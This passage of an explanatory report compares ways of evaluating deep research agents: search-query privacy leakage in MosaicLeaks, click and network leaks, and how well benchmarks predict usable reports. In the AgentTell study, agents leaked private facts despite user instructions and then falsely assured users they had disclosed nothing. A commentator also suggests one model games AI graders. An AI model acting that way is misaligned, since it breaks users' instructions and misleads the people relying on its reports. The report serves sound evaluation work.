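Gemma 4 solved the most chains and leaked the least, so an agent does not have to leak to do well on these tasks. The instruction removed most of Gemma's remaining leakage but made no difference to StepFun's. Where it helped, it seems to have worked mainly by reducing how much agents searched the web, since the wording of their searches changed little.

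### Training for success and for privacy

Gurung and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with rewards for finding and selecting the right documents. On 344 test chains about a company that was not in the training data, the share of chains solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. The trained model made 7.4 web searches per chain instead of 3.8, which gave the observer more queries to draw inferences from. One of its searches was "MediConn Solutions cloud migration 70% completion milestone Q1 2025 month official announcement". Both the 70% figure and the answer the agent was looking for came from the company's files.

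In a separate training run, they added a penalty for leaks. A small classifier estimates the probability P that a set of searches leaks private information, and the training method calculates two costs for each new batch of searches:

direct cost = max(0, P(new batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(recent searches with the new batch) − max(P(recent searches without it), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.3 for the new batch, 0.4 for the recent searches without it, and 0.8 for all of them together. The direct cost is 0, but the mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the agent is penalized for a batch that would be harmless alone.

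With this penalty, the model solved 58.1% of the chains and leaked private data in 6.5%. Both parts of the penalty contributed, since training with either one alone resulted in leakage of about 15%. The model still made more web searches than before training (5.1 per chain), but the share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. In the chain about cloud migration, it searched for general trends in healthcare technology instead of MediConn's milestone.

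A simple filter achieved much of the same reduction without training. Before each search goes out, the filter removes the company's name and other names and specific terms that the agent has seen in the files. For the original Qwen3-4B, it cut leakage from 34.0% to 11.6%, while the share of solved chains stayed at about 49%. Adding the filter to the privacy-trained model reduced leakage to 2.0%. A company that controls its agent's search tool could install such a filter even if it cannot retrain the model.

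### Why task success and leakage belong together

Suppose an evaluator gives two agents the same 100 tasks and gets these results:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 60 | 52 |
| Tasks with a leak | 45 | 6 |
| Tasks solved without a leak | 24 | 49 |

Agent A has the higher task score, but agent B solves twice as many tasks without exposing the company's data. Leakage alone is just as misleading as task score alone, because an agent that never searches the web cannot leak through its searches. In MosaicLeaks, the small model Gemma 3 4B made only 0.3 web searches per chain before training, leaked in 0.7% of chains and solved 7.4%. After privacy-aware training, it leaked in 3.7% and solved 18.9%, so a ranking by leakage alone would put the more useful version lower.

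For the last row of the table, the evaluator must record both whether the agent solved each task and whether it leaked private data. Gurung and colleagues report only the two separate rates, but these are enough to show that the privacy-trained version of Qwen3-4B solved more chains without a leak than the version trained only for success. The privacy-trained version solved 58.1% of the chains and leaked in 6.5%, so it must have solved at least 51.6% without a leak. The version trained only for success leaked in 51.8%, so it solved at most 48.2% without a leak.

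Qiao and colleagues combine the two rates in a harmonic mean. In their benchmark, an agent receives results from several tools, such as a bank statement, a calendar and a contact list, and can infer something sensitive that the task does not require. For example, it might mention in an expense report that an employee seems to be looking for another job. This leak occurs in the agent's final answer instead of its searches. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked in 88.6%, so they avoided a leak in 11.4%:

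combined score = 2 × 98.0 × 11.4 / (98.0 + 11.4) ≈ 20.4

The combined score includes leaks, which the completion rate doesn't measure. However, it weights avoiding a leak and completing a task equally, and a hospital may weigh the two very differently from a bicycle maker, so evaluators should also publish the separate rates.

### What the leakage rates depend on

The observer in MosaicLeaks sees every web search for a task and no others. Gurung and colleagues call this a stress test, and an observer who saw only some of the searches would probably learn less. But a real search provider may know from the account which company is searching, so leaving out the company's name would not hide much from it. The privacy-trained model seems to protect more than the name. Most of the private questions given to the observer name the company, yet the share of chains in which it fully answered at least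 one question fell from 18.7% before training to 3.5% after.

The choice of observer and judge changes the rates considerably. StepFun-3.5-Flash also supplied the verdicts used to train the leak classifier, so the agent might have learned to avoid only the leaks that StepFun detects. To test this, the researchers replaced StepFun with Claude Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge on the searches from 100 chains.

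| Version of Qwen3-4B | Leakage, StepFun | Leakage, Opus 4.7 | Intent revealed, StepFun | Intent revealed, Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.3% | 52.0% | 51.3% | 96.3% |
| Trained for success | 49.7% | 75.7% | 71.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained for success and privacy | 7.3% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 75.7% |

The order is the same with both models, which is good evidence that the training works. But Opus found about twice as much leakage in the privacy-trained model's searches as StepFun did, and it identified what the agent was researching in three quarters of the chains. The training therefore offers little protection when the topic itself is secret, such as a planned takeover. Some of the difference between Opus and StepFun may come from Opus being a more generous judge. Nobody compared either model's leakage verdicts with human judgments, and people may not agree on those judgments.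 SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, note that human and automated verdicts on how agents handle sensitive data can differ because opinions about the task differ.

The secrets are also artificial, since they concern three invented companies and a language model decided which facts were private. The benchmark gives the same weight to leaking the number of job applications a company received as to leaking a compliance failure. Lucky guesses can explain very little of the original 34.0% leakage, however, because leakage fell to 1.1% when the researchers combined the privacy-trained model with a stricter filter.

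The agents in MosaicLeaks answer questions in one to five words, and Gurung and colleagues concede that users are unlikely to ask such questions directly. An agent that writes a report chooses more of its own searches and usually makes many more of them. An observer therefore has more searches to work with, but fewer of them may depend on an exact private figure. The rates from MosaicLeaks cannot be applied to research reports without a separate test.

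### Leaks through clicks and visited sites

An agent can reveal private data through the pages it opens, which a filter on search terms does not check. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents personal details irrelevant to the task and recorded what the agents revealed on the live sites of Amazon and eBay. The agents revealed about five times as much through clicks, scrolling and other navigation as through typed text. Removing the irrelevant details beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9%.

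Newer models have the same problem. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents read a private fact on one simulated website and then completed a task on another. The second site offered options that matched possible secrets and a general option that revealed nothing. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of sessions, although the user had told them not to share personal details. They chose the general option in 31.2% of sessions with a secret and 87.2% of control sessions without one. In about a third of the sessions with a leak, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing, so evaluators cannot rely on an agent's own account.

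Even the list of sites an agent visits can reveal the user's request. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied what an observer, such as an internet provider, could infer from which sites an agent contacts and when. The observer could not see the agent's searches or the pages' content. Research agents visited 70 to 140 sites per request. A model trained on such records recovered more than 73% of the content of users' requests, by the researchers' own measure of similarity.

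These studies each cover one or two ways data can leak. *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of the field by Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under a single privacy policy.

The bicycle maker can still run a basic check, because developers who use OpenAI's deep research models receive a list of the web searches behind each report. The company could plant invented figures in the files for its 30 questions and run a text search for them in that list. This would find any figure the agent had copied, but a person or an observer model would have to read the searches together to find hints about the private data.

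## Do high benchmark scores mean that the reports are useful?

Even if the bicycle maker finds an agent that scores well on public benchmarks and keeps the company's figures out of its searches, the company still needs to know whether its staff can use the reports or will have to redo the work. The research group Epoch AI studied this by giving AI models tasks that its own employees do.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

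For the first round, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

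Epoch graded the models' outputs against the criteria it applies to its employees' work, so a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) calls this a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if a person had submitted it.

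*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. In hand grading, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, yet the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In October, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two did about equally well on Epoch's tasks.

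In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. These faults would matter in any report, and the last is a reason not to rely on an agent to review its own draft.

In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A citation check would not catch this mistake, because the report could describe its own data accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

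Epoch's test is small, and a single employer chose the tasks and the standard. In October it had 11 tasks. With that few, a 17-point lead exceeds the 95% margin of error only if the task-by-task differences between the two models have a standard deviation below about 25 points. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing tasks that models can already do makes it more likely that no model will pass any of the rest. Still, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center in November.

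Another broad test of professional work put the two leading models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, but found it weak at software engineering. Which model is better may depend on the type of work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wants. That could explain some of the gap between its benchmark scores and its results at Epoch, but not where the benchmarks have fixed answers.

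Benchmarks are still of some use for choosing a model, despite Epoch's results. In October, open-weight models struggled even on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and the best of them also trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months on Epoch's cybersecurity index. As in Salesforce's tests, a large benchmark gap seems to predict a difference in real work much more reliably than a small one does.

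### Good averages, few finished reports

An average score doesn't show how many reports are ready to use. Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of the criteria on AA-Briefcase, a 2026 benchmark of long office projects based on thousands of emails, chats and other files. But it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

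Such a large difference is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a report has to meet 20 criteria and the agent meets each with the same probability, independently of the others:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Reports that meet all 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

An improvement from 95% to 98% nearly doubles the share of complete reports, even though it looks small on a leaderboard. In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same reports, so more reports would be complete than the table suggests. A report that misses only a minor criterion may also be usable. A benchmark can account for this by marking the criteria a report must meet to be usable, as ResearchRubrics does, and publishing the share of reports that meet all of them.

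The Remote Labor Index is a more practical test that uses freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, videos and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's and decide whether it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2026 success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent at the benchmark's release succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Few of these projects resemble a research report, so the rates do not predict how many battery reports the bicycle maker could use. Evaluators could judge reports the same way, though, if they had a professional's report to compare with each one.

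### Finding the evidence or working with it

A company that wants better reports also needs to know where they go wrong. If an agent fails to find the evidence, a better search tool may help. If it finds the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion, the company needs a better model or an expert to check the reasoning.

In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (December 2025), the phone maker OPPO's research team sorted the failures of 2025 agents into categories. The team built a benchmark called FINDER from the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench (Du et al.). Seven experts rewrote the short requests to specify details such as length, scope and format. They also drafted checklists, which Gemini 2.5 Flash refined into a total of 419 items.

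More detailed requests seem to have made accurate citation harder. Google's agent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a citation accuracy of 57.1% on FINDER, compared with 81.4% in the original test in spring 2025. OpenAI's agent, with o3, fell from 78.0% to 66.0%. The agents and the web may also have changed between the tests, but a score on short requests doesn't reliably predict performance on detailed ones.

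To classify the failures, the OPPO team had five language models describe what went wrong in about 1,000 reports. It merged the descriptions into 14 types of failure, and three experts tested the categories on samples of up to 54 runs. The types fall into three groups:

- Generation accounted for over 39% of failures. A typical example is content that sounds professional but has no support.
- Retrieval accounted for over 32%, and includes failures to check facts or to combine the evidence.
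- Reasoning accounted for the rest, less than 29%, and includes failures to understand the request or to plan the work.

The team also scored each system on each group, with a formula that makes moderate failure rates look good:

score = 100 × cos(failures per 100 tasks × 0.9°)

A system with 23 failures per 100 tasks still scores 93.5. The table converts the published scores of six systems back into failures per 100 tasks and adds the share of checklist items their reports met.

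| System (2025) | Reasoning | Retrieval | Generation | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 | 66.6% |
| OpenAI, o4-mini | 23 | 46 | 70 | 56.1% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 47 | 74 | 71 | 57.5% |
| Perplexity | 66 | 59 | 80 | 51.6% |
| MiroFlow, English | 63 | 69 | 90 | 72.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 80 | 80 | 69 | 67.5% |

MiroFlow met more checklist items than any other system tested, but it had the most generation failures of these six. Tongyi came second on the checklist and last on RACE, which compares a report with a reference report. Across all 13 configurations, the rank correlation between RACE and the checklist was only about 0.32. If both measured a report's usefulness well, they should agree more closely.

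The boundary between the groups is also uncertain. For example, an agent that cannot find the start date of the battery rule may invent one. The invented date is a generation failure, but a successful search would have prevented it.

In *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) attribute even more of the agents' failures to what happens after the search. They built the benchmark, released in May 2026, because leading products already scored so high on older tests that the results barely distinguished one product from another. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent fills in a table by answering eight questions about each of eight entities. In a task on the Chinese electric car market, for example, the entities are carmakers such as BYD and NIO, and one question is about each company's gross profit per vehicle.

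The eight questions test four abilities:

| Ability | Questions per task | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 1 | Find a figure that a source states directly |
| Derivation | 4 | Calculate a figure from several published ones |
| Reasoning | 2 | Work out what would follow in a given scenario or if a trend continued |
| Calibration | 1 | Resolve conflicts between sources, or recognize that no reliable figure exists |

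GPT-5.5 grades each answer as 1, 0.5, 0.25 or 0 by comparing it with a reference answer. If no authoritative source gives the figure, an agent earns full marks for explaining that the figure is not available and zero for any precise number. On a sample of 200 answers, agreement between the grader and human verdicts had a kappa of 0.82.

The best of nine systems, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 33.4%, and the weakest scored 16.8%. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, though the reference answers limit how much it could favor its own work. The other eight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the software around the model may also have affected the lead. GPT-5.5's average is a poor guide to its performance on any single task, since its scores ranged from 16.8% to 92.2%.

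Xie and colleagues attribute 12% to 14% of errors to retrieval and more than 70% to derivation and calibration. The stronger models most often left a calculation incomplete (31% of their errors), while the weaker ones most often gave a precise figure that the evidence did not support (38%). Unsupported figures are worse for a customer, because an analyst can see that a calculation is missing and finish it, but an invented profit per vehicle looks the same as a real one.

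The scores reported by Xie and colleagues leave room for doubt about their conclusion that retrieval is not the bottleneck. GPT-5.5 scored only 37.8% on the retrieval questions, about five points more than on the derivation questions, so it was far from reliable even when a source stated the figure directly. The time limit may explain part of the low score. An agent has 30 minutes and 200 tool calls to give 64 answers, or about 28 seconds and three calls per answer, and it gets zero for any answer it does not reach.

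The conclusion also conflicts with earlier results. On BrowseComp-Plus and HERB, models did well when they had the evidence and far worse when they had to search for it. Those models date from 2025, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. Once an agent has found the right page for a BrowseComp question, little work remains. In DeepWeb-Bench, seven of the eight questions in each task require the agent to calculate, project or weigh evidence after the search.

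For the battery report, listing every rule in force is mostly a search problem, and estimating the cost of compliance is mostly a derivation problem. An evaluator could measure the two abilities separately by also running the agent with all the necessary sources supplied, as BrowseComp-Plus and HERB did. This is more reliable than having someone read a failed report and decide which step went wrong, because one failure often leads to another.

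### The case for shared benchmarks

Hand grading would be impractical for many of these comparisons. The DeepWeb-Bench results include 55,936 graded answers, which would take one person more than 930 hours at one minute each, and new models would require another round of grading. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that Epoch's method takes more work than most standard benchmarks. Other researchers can't easily repeat it, because the standard depends on what Epoch's staff consider acceptable.

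A shared benchmark gives many developers the same tasks and can reveal a decline that customers might take months to notice. On FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored below Claude Opus 4.6. Even if the test itself partly explains the lower score, the result gives a company reason to compare the two versions on its own work before switching. A benchmark can be useful for this without closely resembling a customer's work.

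Progress on work-like benchmarks should also correlate with real usefulness, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), which reviewed three of them in February 2026, including the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval. But Brand and Burnham warn that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

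Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* is more critical. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. The article takes this as evidence that the benchmark misses much of what work requires. That is only part of the explanation, because cost, liability, habit and other factors may slow companies' adoption of even a very capable agent. Small economic effects are therefore weak evidence against any particular benchmark. Comparing scores directly with what happens when people use the reports would provide much better evidence.

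### Measuring the value of a report

The most direct measure for the bicycle maker is how much expert time an agent saves. Suppose its compliance officer needs eight hours to write a report on one country. With an agent, she first checks its report. If the report is usable, she is done, and if not, she writes her own from scratch. The average saving is:

time saved = share of usable reports × time to write one − time to check one

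| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable reports | 60% | 50% |
| Time to check a report | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time saved | 1.8 hours | 3 hours |

Agent A would probably lead on a benchmark, but agent B saves more time because its reports are easier to check. Agent B might cite the exact passage for each claim, while agent A cites 40-page documents. The officer would lose time with an agent whose reports take three hours to check and are usable only 30% of the time. Most benchmarks do not measure checking time, although an evaluator could record it with a stopwatch. A fair trial would randomly choose which requests the officer does with the agent, and have an expert grade all the finished reports without knowing which ones used it. Without the grading, the trial could miss that the officer saved time by accepting worse reports.

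Errors do damage when they survive review and affect decisions. Suppose one agent's reports contain six obvious errors on average and the officer catches 90% of them, so 0.6 errors per report get through. Another agent's reports contain only three errors on average, but these are plausible and she catches 60%, so 1.2 get through. A benchmark that counts errors would rank the second agent higher, although twice as many of its errors get past her. The professional-sounding inventions in the OPPO study are probably plausible errors like these.

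Researchers can measure this by having people review reports with known errors. *Confluence for 7.5.26* (2026), a newsletter, describes such an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and a team from Boston Consulting Group. Participants had 20 minutes to review five documents. The researchers told some participants that the documents came from an AI tool, others that they came from an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, and the rest that they came from a person named Alex. Participants then made decisions such as how closely to check a document before approving it. The bicycle maker could adapt the method by planting a few errors in battery reports, such as a wrong start date, and counting how many its staff miss. It would have to correct the reports before anyone acted on them.

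Repeat use is easier to measure, since a company can count how often employees return to an agent. But employees may return because the agent is quick, because their manager expects it, or because they haven't noticed its errors. A drop in use is easier to interpret, especially if the employees who checked the reports most carefully stop first. Repeat use is therefore better evidence when an evaluator combines it with the other two measures.

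To test whether any of these measures is linked to benchmark scores, researchers would do better to compare individual reports than agents, because reports provide more data. With only six agents, the correlation between score and time saved would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If two agents each answered the company's 30 test questions, an evaluator could grade all 60 reports with a benchmark's rubric and then time how long an expert took to make each one usable. If reports with higher scores did not take less time to fix, the company would have little reason to choose an agent by that benchmark.
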